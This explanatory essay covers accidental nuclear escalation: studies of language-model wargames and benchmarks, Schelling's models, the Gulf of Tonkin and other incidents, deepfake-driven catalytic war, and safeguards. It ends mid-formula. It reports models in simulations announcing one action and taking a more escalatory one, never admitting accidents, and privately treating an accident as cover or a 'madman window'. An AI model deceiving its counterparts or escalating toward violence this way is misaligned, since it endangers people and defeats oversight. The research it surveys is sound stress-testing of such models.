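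On each turn, a model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game.

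The simulation included accidents. If a model chose to announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, or chose any more escalatory action, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with one that was one to three steps more escalatory. The chance rose with the assessed risk of miscalculation. The program notified only the player whose action it had changed, so the opponent saw the harsher action with no sign that it was unintended.

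| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, which is the source of the "95 per cent" in many headlines. Two of the steps above that level are threats rather than strikes, so the figure may include a few games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

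All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen battlefield nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program moved them up three steps to an attack on the enemy's capital and population. Both games ended on that turn, so neither model could explain the accident or respond to it.

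### Nobody admitted an accident

The program produced 46 accidents across 18 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but no model ever did. In their private reasoning, models sometimes treated an accident as an opportunity. GPT-5.2 wrote that one had opened "a 'madman' window", because the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Claude wrote that an accident could provide cover for a nuclear move it was about to make on purpose.

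Opponents mistook accidents for deliberate choices. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival had "a consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini concluded that Claude's leaders were willing to break international norms to avoid looking weak. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. Payne makes a similar slip in several footnotes, writing that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war in the two games where he attributes it to the accident rule in the main text.

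But an opponent in this tournament who assumed that Claude had escalated on purpose would usually have been right. Once Claude was well into the nuclear steps, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions, and a rule that changed at most about 15 per cent of actions can explain only a small part of that. Admitting an accident might not have helped much, since a model that had escalated on purpose could also claim one. No model tried it, so nobody knows whether an opponent would have believed it.

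Opponents were also unlikely to de-escalate after an accident. They de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Payne did not count accidents separately, but an opponent that could not tell an accident from a deliberate action had no reason to respond to it more mildly.

All this suggests that the models did little to damp accidents. It is unclear how far they amplified them, because Payne ran no matching games with the accident rule switched off. Only one game in the tournament stayed below the level of tactical nuclear use, so at least two of the three games without accidents must have reached it, which means the models could escalate that far deliberately.

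Under the rule, accidents could only make an action more escalatory, whereas real failures can also make one less so, as when an order does not arrive or a missile does not leave its silo. Accidents were also frequent. With a 10 per cent chance per nuclear-level action, two players who each take four such actions have a 57 per cent chance of at least one accident. The rule is useful for studying responses to accidents, but it makes the tournament a bad guide to how often a crisis would end in all-out war.

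### A false warning of a first strike

One of Payne's seven scenarios resembles a false alarm. Its briefing tells each leader that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack and may launch within hours. It also says that the side that strikes first will probably survive, while hesitating risks annihilation. The warning is false for both leaders, because neither side has planned an attack when the game begins.

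Playing against Gemini, Claude doubted the warning. It noted that its briefing elsewhere rated the country's intelligence about the enemy as only moderately reliable, and reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. It first returned its forces to their original positions, and Gemini then also de-escalated. But by the seventh turn Claude was issuing a "final warning" about nuclear retaliation, and it went on to win.

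Gemini's game against GPT-5.2 went much worse. On the fourth turn Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, reasoning that "the window for preemptive action is closing". By then it had information beyond the briefing. According to Gemini's written reasoning, GPT-5.2 had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row while steadily increasing its actual use of nuclear weapons. The briefing's false warning may have helped to produce the danger it described, and a government's fear of attack can lead to a real attack in the same way.

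These are single games, and another run might have gone differently, but Claude's doubt began with a line about the quality of the evidence. A briefing that offered only "high confidence" would have given Claude, or a president, less basis for doubt.

### Deadlines and the reward for winning

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The deadlines hardly affected how far Claude usually escalated, but they greatly changed GPT-5.2's play and results. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one game out of six and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Near the end of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover", then used a nuclear weapon and won.

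This result matters for missile warning because a decision window is also a deadline. A model that looks cautious in a test without time pressure may not stay cautious with fifteen minutes left. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in their stories. They included the one about an imminent first strike and another about a plot to overthrow the government. The briefing for the overthrow scenario said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario.

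No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to send all forces back to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this alarming, though the scoring makes it less surprising, because the side that took the milder action lost territory. The rules also counted all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a leader who launched alone could win.

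Some evidence suggests that the goal matters more than the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers, both played by AI. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched. They ran each version only a few times. The players could write their own moves instead of picking from a list, which may be part of why the first two versions escalated less than Payne's games.

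Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the escalation comes from the training data instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter adversaries, and far less has been written about how to accept defeat. A model trained on such texts would learn many more arguments for escalating than for backing down. Both explanations could be right, because an instruction to win may bring out reasoning that the model learned from its training data. Panda and Reddie also warn that these games are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders behave.

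### One model, three very different results

Most of the studies ran too few games for firm statistics. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead used short questions, asked on a much larger scale. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

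The share of escalation answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose actual use less than 2 per cent of the time. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked a model only once would not see this variation.

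The benchmark tests alarming language, though it includes no false alarms. Without changing the events in the scenario, Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to one version of each escalation question. One called the situation a threat to the state's survival, and the other raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. Nuclear answers rose modestly in three models, by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

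A bigger limitation is that the models could not ask for more information, for example by advising the president to wait for the radar. Asking for more information is usually the best response to a doubtful report, but Jensen and colleagues list it among the options they left out.

The language a prompt is written in can affect a model's advice far more than a couple of alarming sentences in it. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a ten-round contest. Only that country had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and, according to the prompt, the leadership expected to win. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages, for a country that was losing, level or comfortably ahead.

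When the country was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 per cent of the time in English and never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, the rate fell from 93 per cent in English to 17 per cent in Japanese. The difference seems to come mostly from the language the model reasons in. In a follow-up test of the winning case using English prompts, Claude launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the original rate of 40 per cent.

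Using Japanese did not make every model less likely to launch. Five of the nine launched in most cases regardless of language. Other languages had no consistent effect either. When the country was ahead, French cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 per cent to zero but raised Gemini Pro 3.1's from 53 per cent to 100. France has nuclear weapons, and a safety test conducted only in English could lead its officials to overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on which model they used.

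GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Task | Choice of nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against another over many turns | Reached that level or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear power on the final move | 93 to 100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a nuclear power on a single crisis | Under 2% of answers |

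The figures are not directly comparable, because a game gives the model many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question gives it only one. Even so, they vary too widely to establish a general willingness by GPT-5.2 to use nuclear weapons. Much of the variation comes from the task and the wording.

Companies have also replaced the models in Payne's tournament, and newer ones may behave differently. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blog post describing an informal test, suggests that some newer models are still sensitive to wording. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could order a conventional strike that would save 1,000 of a country's civilians by killing 1,000 of the enemy's. It did so in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Opus 5.5, both from the same company.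 The samples were small, but the results are a reason to test each new version separately.

### Would any leader listen?

P. W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, thinks much of this research focuses on the wrong question. In AI Frontiers in June 2026, he argued that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. He says leaders would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, and voters would punish any who let it choose a nuclear war. Authoritarian rulers, in his view, are even less inclined to share such power. He also argues that armed forces have little use for AI help, because nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

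He is probably right about delegation, and many of the researchers agree with him. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI's announcement of the benchmark it helped build, states, "We do not think AI should make nuclear decisions." If he is right, a model that launches missiles in a game is weak evidence about how a real war would start.

His argument about advice is less convincing, because advice can shape a leader's judgement before there is anything to overrule. Jensen and colleagues argue that models may influence the assessments and options that reach decision-makers even if people keep the final choice. A language model's mistake set in motion the 2026 operation to board the Chinese ship, although nobody had delegated that decision to a model. The survey experiment by Slovic and Lin suggests that a list of options can also steer a choice without a recommendation. A staff officer who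 asked a model to draft the options might pass on the option of a nuclear threat that the model would have left out on the next run, and the president would never know that a model had been involved.

Singer partly agrees, since he thinks AI is making war more likely by adding to misperception, and he wants people to focus on that rather than on machines that launch missiles. The remaining disagreement is about whether simulated crises help. They can expose a model's faults before anyone relies on it, such as treating every accident as an attack, but they cannot show that the model is safe to rely on. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that such games are best used for now to stress-test the models themselves.

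The reply to Singer also still lacks evidence it needs. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues recorded only what a model chose, not whether its advice changed people's decisions. To test that, researchers would need to give some people a false alarm with a model's assessment of it, give others only the alarm, and compare their decisions about whether to fire.

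## How one mistaken use of force spreads

The language models in Payne's tournament usually treated an opponent's accident as deliberate. Real governments have also had to respond to force used by mistake, and in most well-documented cases the fighting went no further. The main exception is the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, when reports of a naval attack that never happened led the United States to launch air strikes and helped bring it into the Vietnam War.

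After a false signal has led to a strike, a shootdown or an alert, escalation depends on whether the other side responds and whether its response provokes another.

### The burglar downstairs

Two sides can end up fighting even if neither wants to. The best-known explanation is in the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

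In an earlier paper for RAND, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), he asked whether fears like these could turn a small risk of attack into a large one even if both sides were rational. In his first model, they could not. Suppose each country values peace at 1, making a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5, and a war that both start at once at 0. Each also has some chance, P, of attacking without good reason, perhaps because an officer makes a mistake. A country that holds back can expect:

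(1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.5)

A country that attacks can expect:

(1 − P) × 0.5 + P × 0

Holding back is better than attacking as long as P, the probability that the other country attacks, is below 50 per cent. If P is 20 per cent, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.4. Neither country has a reason to attack, and each knows that the other has none, so the fear does not grow. If one country becomes more than 50 per cent likely to attack, the other attacks in self-defence. The first country expects this and attacks too.

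This result depends on both countries knowing how large the risk is, and a mistaken strike makes the risk much harder to judge. The country that was hit may think there is an 80 per cent chance of another attack when the true figure is 5 per cent. Its rival, which knows the strike was a mistake, may not realise how frightened the victim is.

The threshold also depends on the advantage of striking first. If a surprise attack were worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, the threshold would fall from 50 to 10 per cent. Believing that a new weapon favours the attacker can therefore make a crisis more dangerous, even if the belief is wrong. Railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the defender, but before 1914 many people thought they favoured the attacker. AI Frontiers argues that this belief helped to speed up the move towards war, and that many people now think AI favours whoever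 strikes first.

Schelling then built a model in which fear does multiply. Each country has a warning system and decides how much evidence it needs before it fires. If it accepts weaker evidence, it misses fewer real attacks but fires on more false alarms. When one country becomes more likely to attack, the other usually accepts weaker evidence, and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake. The first country then accepts weaker evidence too.

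A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that when one country's chance of attacking rises by one percentage point, the other's rises by *s* points. If some outside event adds one point to the first country's chance, the second country's reaction adds another *s*² points to it, and so on:

1 + *s*² + *s*⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − *s*²)

If *s* is 0.5, the original point grows to about 1.3 points. If *s* is 0.9, it grows to about 5.3. If *s* is 1 or more, the increases continue until something outside the model stops them. In Schelling's fuller version, the two countries can react differently, and the risks settle only if the product of their reactions is below 1.

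### Alerts and public promises

Many of the steps that protect a country's forces also prepare them to attack. Bombers that take off to avoid being hit on the ground can fly on towards an enemy, and submarines that leave port to hide can also fire. The other side sees the movement but not the reason for it. If it raises its own alert as a precaution, that looks to the first country like evidence that it was right to worry.

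An alert can also make a war less likely. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) distinguishes between forces prone to accidents and forces prone to accidental war. Keeping some bombers in the air at all times may cause more accidents, but it prevents a surprise attack on their bases from destroying them all. The government can then wait for better evidence, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to expect a hasty attack.

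An alert can be hard to end. If both countries are ready to strike, the first to stand down becomes more vulnerable, so each may wait for the other. The longer they wait, the more time there is for a false alarm, and officers on high alert are more likely to take one seriously.

Public promises can have a similar effect. Schelling thought war could occur because both sides had committed to positions that could not be reconciled, especially if backing down would leave one of them temporarily exposed to attack. Audience costs add to this pressure. By the time a president learns that there was no attack to avenge, the other side may have made a promise of its own.

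### How conventional strikes can threaten nuclear forces

A mistaken strike may start a conventional war that becomes nuclear without any further false signals. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, argued that pressure to use nuclear weapons could arise naturally from conventional fighting. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, summarises the three causes Posen identified: the confusion of war, military plans that favour the offensive, and the security dilemma, in which a country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe.

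Suppose a country shoots down an enemy aircraft by mistake, and the enemy retaliates against its air defences. To protect its pilots, the enemy also bombs radars and a command centre. If the command centre also controls nuclear missiles, the country under attack may think the enemy is trying to disarm it. It then faces what strategists call "use-or-lose" pressure, the fear that any weapons it doesn't fire soon will be destroyed or cut off from their commanders.

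Nuclear and conventional forces sometimes share facilities. Acton (2018) notes that some American and Russian ports host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons, and that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades. All three countries appear to plan conventional attacks on such targets in a war. In its 2019 report on China's military, quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the Pentagon acknowledged part of this danger. It said that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could accidentally weaken China's control of its nuclear forces and create use-or-lose pressure.

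Many of these strikes would make military sense to the people who ordered them. Destroying the enemy's radars makes a pilot safer, whatever else the radars are for. This kind of escalation is harder to prevent than a simple mistake because it can happen without anyone misreading a sensor or disobeying an order.

### A simple model of reprisals

A branching model, of the kind that epidemiologists use for infections, shows why a small change in how readily states retaliate could matter so much. Suppose each forceful act provokes an average of R more. The first act leads to R acts, these lead to R² more, and the expected total is:

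1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

The formula works only while R is below 1.

| Average number of further acts that each act provokes (R) | Expected total, including the first act |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite average |

Raising R, the average number of reprisals each act provokes, from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an act to the average chain, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90 acts. A government with R close to 1 might not notice how dangerous its retaliation had become, because most incidents would still end quickly. If R is 0.9 and the number of reprisals follows a Poisson distribution, about 41 per cent of chains end with the first act and more than half have no more than two acts. The average is still ten acts because a few chains are very long.

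Even when R is above 1, many chains die out. If R is 1.2, about 69 per cent die out and the rest grow without limit. There would then be about an even chance that at least four out of five incidents would stay contained, so a run of contained incidents is weak evidence that the next one will be contained too.

The model is much too simple to predict a war. It treats R as fixed, but governments can change it from one day to the next. In the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, an analyst who estimated R on the third day would probably have put it above 1, but the two governments agreed to a ceasefire the next day. As Schelling put it, "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Governments run out of missiles and money, and they bargain. Johnson notes that they can also move down the escalation ladder or skip rungs on it.

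The model also counts every act as equal, although one very large attack may provoke a different response from ten small ones. It may even shorten the fighting. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that may turn nuclear by accident at any moment. If *n* is the rate of such accidents, *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how quickly wars end by conventional means, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is:

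*n* / (*n* + α / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

When *n* is small, an evenly matched war carries almost three times the nuclear risk of a war in which one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. The even war lasts longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. Schram thinks this could help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly. The result is a poor argument for massive retaliation, though, because the model leaves out the possibility that a heavier first attack is more likely to provoke a nuclear response. Schram suggests that future research should look at this.

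### The attack that never happened

The Gulf of Tonkin incident began on 2 August 1964, when North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox in international waters. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) describes this attack as beyond doubt. Two nights later, the Maddox was back in the gulf with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy. Their commander, Captain John Herrick, had reason to expect trouble, because the United States was supporting secret South Vietnamese raids on North Vietnam's coast and he had told his superiors that the North Vietnamese thought his patrol was part of them.

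An American listening post then warned of another attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Encounters in the Tonkin Gulf*, the message it intercepted was mainly about towing and refuelling boats, though one line ordered unspecified "military operations". At 7:46 that evening, the Maddox's radar showed three possible enemy vessels about 40 miles to the east, though the crew would have expected an attack from the west. Over the next two hours, the Maddox tracked at least eight such contacts and the Turner Joy reported four more. At 9:37, the Maddox's sonar detected a burst of noise, which the crew took for a torpedo.

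Herrick could not see more than a few feet in the dark. He concluded that torpedo boats were closing in and sent an emergency message, which reached President Lyndon Johnson at breakfast in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). The two destroyers spent much of the night manoeuvring and firing at targets that were not there.

The radar, the sonar and the intercepted message were not independent, though they seemed to support one another. Because of the warning, the crews knew what to look for, and they interpreted unclear readings to match. Some of the noises they took for torpedoes were probably their own ship turning sharply.

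Herrick soon blamed many of the reports on "freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonar men", in a cable quoted by War History Online's *Deep Water, Dark Secrets*, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. The cable reached Washington about ten hours before Johnson went on television to announce air strikes. In later messages, Herrick told his superiors that he was sure the original ambush had been real but that the rest of the night was confusing.

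Officials in Washington relied heavily on intercepted communications that seemed to confirm the attack. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005) summarises the findings of Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. Hanyok concluded that the attack had never happened and that the agency had presented its intelligence in a way that kept decision-makers from seeing the full story. National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* quotes the finding that analysts made the intelligence "fit the claim" of an attack. The intercepts failed as a check on the ships' reports because analysts had adjusted the evidence to agree with them.

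On 5 August, American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese patrol-boat bases and an oil depot. North Vietnamese gunners shot down two of the planes; one pilot was killed and the other was captured. Two days later Congress authorised Johnson to use force in South-East Asia, with only two votes against. Sustained bombing of the North began in March 1965, and American combat troops landed in the South the same month.

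It is hard to say how much of this followed from the false contacts. American officials had drafted a congressional resolution and chosen possible bombing targets months earlier, and North Vietnam was already supporting an insurgency in the South. Without the false contacts on 4 August, another incident might have served the same purpose. An attack on an American base at Pleiku in February 1965 gave the United States a reason to resume bombing. Afterwards, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy compared such incidents to streetcars, meaning that another would always come along.

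But Johnson had not ordered air strikes after the real attack of 2 August. Without reports of a second attack, he would probably not have ordered them that week, and Congress might have debated a resolution for longer. The false signal probably brought the wider war sooner and increased political support for it, though the war might well have come anyway.

### Four mistakes that stayed contained

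On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter. They shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States acknowledged within hours that it had hit an airliner but got several details wrong, including that the plane had been descending towards the ship. Iran called the shootdown deliberate and took its case to the United Nations and later to the International Court of Justice.

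Iran's leaders did not openly retaliate for the shootdown. They were losing ground to Iraq after nearly eight years of war, and fifteen days after it they accepted a UN ceasefire resolution. Some historians think the shootdown helped convince them that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. If so, the mistake shortened the war because Iran feared escalation. Investigators at first suspected that Iran had ordered the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 that December in revenge, but a court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer.

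Iran shot down the second airliner, also during a confrontation with the United States. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Its air defences were expecting an American reply. A few hours later, one of their crews mistook Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 for a cruise missile soon after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Most of them were Iranian or Canadian, and many had ties to both countries.

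Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting the error. The delay caused protests in Tehran and a long legal dispute, but no military response. The governments with the strongest grievances, such as Canada's and Ukraine's, were not in a military confrontation with Iran. Washington and Tehran had also signalled that morning that they were ready to stop.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the intrusion the next day, and a day later India admitted that it had fired the missile by mistake during maintenance. A single unarmed missile in a quiet month was an unlikely way to start a war. Press reports said that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile in response but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong.

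On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. Early news reports, citing an American intelligence official, said that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a member of NATO. Ukraine's president also blamed Russia. Poland put some of its forces on higher readiness and held emergency talks with its allies. Within hours, President Biden said that the missile's path made it unlikely to have come from Russia. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders had concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

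| Incident | Intentions beforehand | Deaths in the incident | Time to an explanation | Interest in stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Washington had plans for bombing ready | None | Doubts within hours, official admission after decades | Weak on both sides |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | US and Iranian forces were already clashing | 290 | Admission the same day, with errors | Strong in Iran, which was exhausted |
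| Flight 752, 2020 | Iran expected an American strike | 176 | Three days | Strong in Washington and Tehran |
| Indian missile, 2022 | No crisis | None | Two days | Strong on both sides |
| Przewodów, 2022 | NATO wanted to stay out of the war | 2 | About a day | Strong in NATO |

The number of deaths does not explain which incidents spread. Nobody died in the supposed Gulf of Tonkin attack of 1964, which led to a wider war, while the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 killed 290 people and did not. The speed of an explanation is not a much better guide, because it also matters whether the government deciding how to respond wants one. A quick explanation probably helped after the missile strike on Przewodów, where allied leaders were waiting for evidence before they decided what to do. But in 2020 Iran denied for three days that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner, and no war followed. In 1964,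 Captain Herrick's doubts about the Tonkin attack reached Washington hours before the United States retaliated, and it went ahead anyway.

Interest in stopping fits all five cases, but partly because historians judge it with the outcome in mind. They know that Iran accepted a ceasefire in 1988, so they describe the country as exhausted. If Iran had retaliated, they might have called it desperate. Existing plans are better evidence because officials wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. The 1964 case is the only one in which the government that received the false signal had a plan to use more force that it had not yet carried out.

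In the four contained cases, nobody meant to attack the country or the passengers they hit, so the government responsible could call it an accident, though Ukraine never accepted the blame for Przewodów. In 1964, by contrast, Johnson deliberately ordered air strikes because he believed a false report. A government cannot blame such strikes on a technical failure, and the country it bombed has suffered a real attack. The four cases are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a leader fired missiles in response to a false alarm.

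### A war that a third party starts

In a catalytic war, the false signal comes from someone who wants two other countries to fight. During the Cold War, strategists worried mainly that a small or new nuclear power would draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a war. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* uses the same idea. As Schelling summarises it, Albania bombs Naples, the trouble spreads to Cairo, bombs from there fall on Washington, and the Americans then retaliate against Russia.

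A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party provokes between other countries. None has occurred, and many strategists considered the idea unworkable. *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) argues that technology has made it more plausible. A group that wanted to cause a nuclear explosion once had to build or steal a weapon. With convincing fakes and AI-assisted hacking, it might be able to provoke a country that already has one. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson describes a "double-sided" attack, in which an instigator strikes two rivals at once and makes each believe the other is responsible.

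In one of his fictional scenarios, someone floods the internet with false satellite images and location data that seem to show a country moving its mobile nuclear missiles. A rival under pressure from its generals cannot tell whether the images are real, and launches what it thinks is a pre-emptive strike. In another, hackers working for one state leak a deepfake of a second state's commanders planning to attack a third, and feed it into the third state's AI-assisted intelligence system.

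Johnson is probably right that more people can now produce the first false signal, but that does not mean they can start a war. Although almost anyone can post a fake video, far fewer people could corrupt a missile-warning system, and Johnson accepts that less sophisticated groups probably cannot do so yet. The number of possible instigators has grown most for the deceptions that governments can check most easily.

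A double-sided deception also has to fool two governments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the lie each hour, and that they investigate independently. The chance that both still believe it is about 71 per cent after 15 minutes, but less than 2 per cent after three hours. The instigator therefore needs a crisis in which leaders think they have only minutes to act.

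Each of the two targets also knows something that would expose the lie. A country falsely accused of moving its missiles knows where they are, and it would gain from convincing its rival that they haven't moved. Schelling thought that in such a case the two governments might reassure each other that neither was treating the incident as an attack. But this reassurance is hard to trust, because a country planning an attack would offer it too.

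An instigator may need to deceive only one of two countries. In Johnson's deepfake scenario, if one state believes the video and strikes, the other responds to a real attack. The deception has to last only until the first strike, and exposing it afterwards would mainly help people who were already looking for a way to stop the fighting.

The closest real case may be a hoax phone call on 28 November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still attacking Mumbai. Someone posing as India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, tracked down the real minister, who denied making the call. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had used a smuggled mobile phone in a Pakistani prison.

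The caller used no AI and deceived only one government, at a time when Pakistan already had reason to expect an Indian attack. The call led only to an alert. Voice cloning would make a similar call more convincing today, but a third country could still phone the real minister.

An outsider can probably prolong a war more easily than start one. Countries already fighting have forces in position and little trust in each other, and a hoax only has to delay a ceasefire. If Linvill is right about the Vahidi quotation, whoever invented it was trying to prolong a war.

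## Measures that interrupt the chain

The danger from the hoax call of November 2008 passed once Condoleezza Rice reached the minister the caller was impersonating. She improvised that check, but governments and researchers have also designed permanent measures for each link between a false signal and a war. Some of these have not been put into practice.

The probabilities of the links multiply, so halving any one of them halves the risk from a given trigger, and halving four cuts it to a sixteenth. That favours several modest measures over one ambitious one. This calculation holds only if a measure at one link doesn't change the probabilities of the others, which is not always true. For example, if a warning system produces fewer false alarms, leaders become more likely to believe those that remain.

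### Preventing and exposing false signals

Checking warnings against independent sensors has the best record of any measure in this section. Comparing NORAD's displays with the sensor data showed within minutes that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false. The check fails when a missile launched from a nearby submarine leaves no time for a second reading, when crisis rules allow a response based on one sensor, or when the same program processes both feeds.

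The same check takes far fewer resources outside missile warning. An analyst can ask whether a single event could plausibly make both sources wrong and, if so, count them as one source. Applying this check to the Gulf of Tonkin reports would have left much less evidence of an attack. For the Chinese ship in 2026, any information about the cargo that the language model had not processed, such as shipping papers or a port inspection, would have been an independent source.

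#### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for faults before they cause an alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. They are meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States commissioned one in 1990 from a panel led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct them.

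A reviewer in 1978 might have prevented the false alarm of November 1979 by asking whether test data could reach NORAD's live display. But NORAD already knew about the problem, so a review helps only if someone has to act on its findings. The faulty chip of 1980 was harder to foresee, although a reviewer could have noticed that NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the other command posts.

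AI makes the reviewers' work harder. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement remained central. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that these assumptions may no longer hold. It also points out that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review could also be out of date within months if the supplier replaces the model.

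#### Signed statements

A digital signature could quickly show whether an official statement came from the government named on it. The government keeps one number, the private key, secret and publishes another, the public key. Software reduces the message to a number called a hash, *h*, which will almost certainly change if anyone alters a word. In RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, the signer then calculates

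s = h^d mod n

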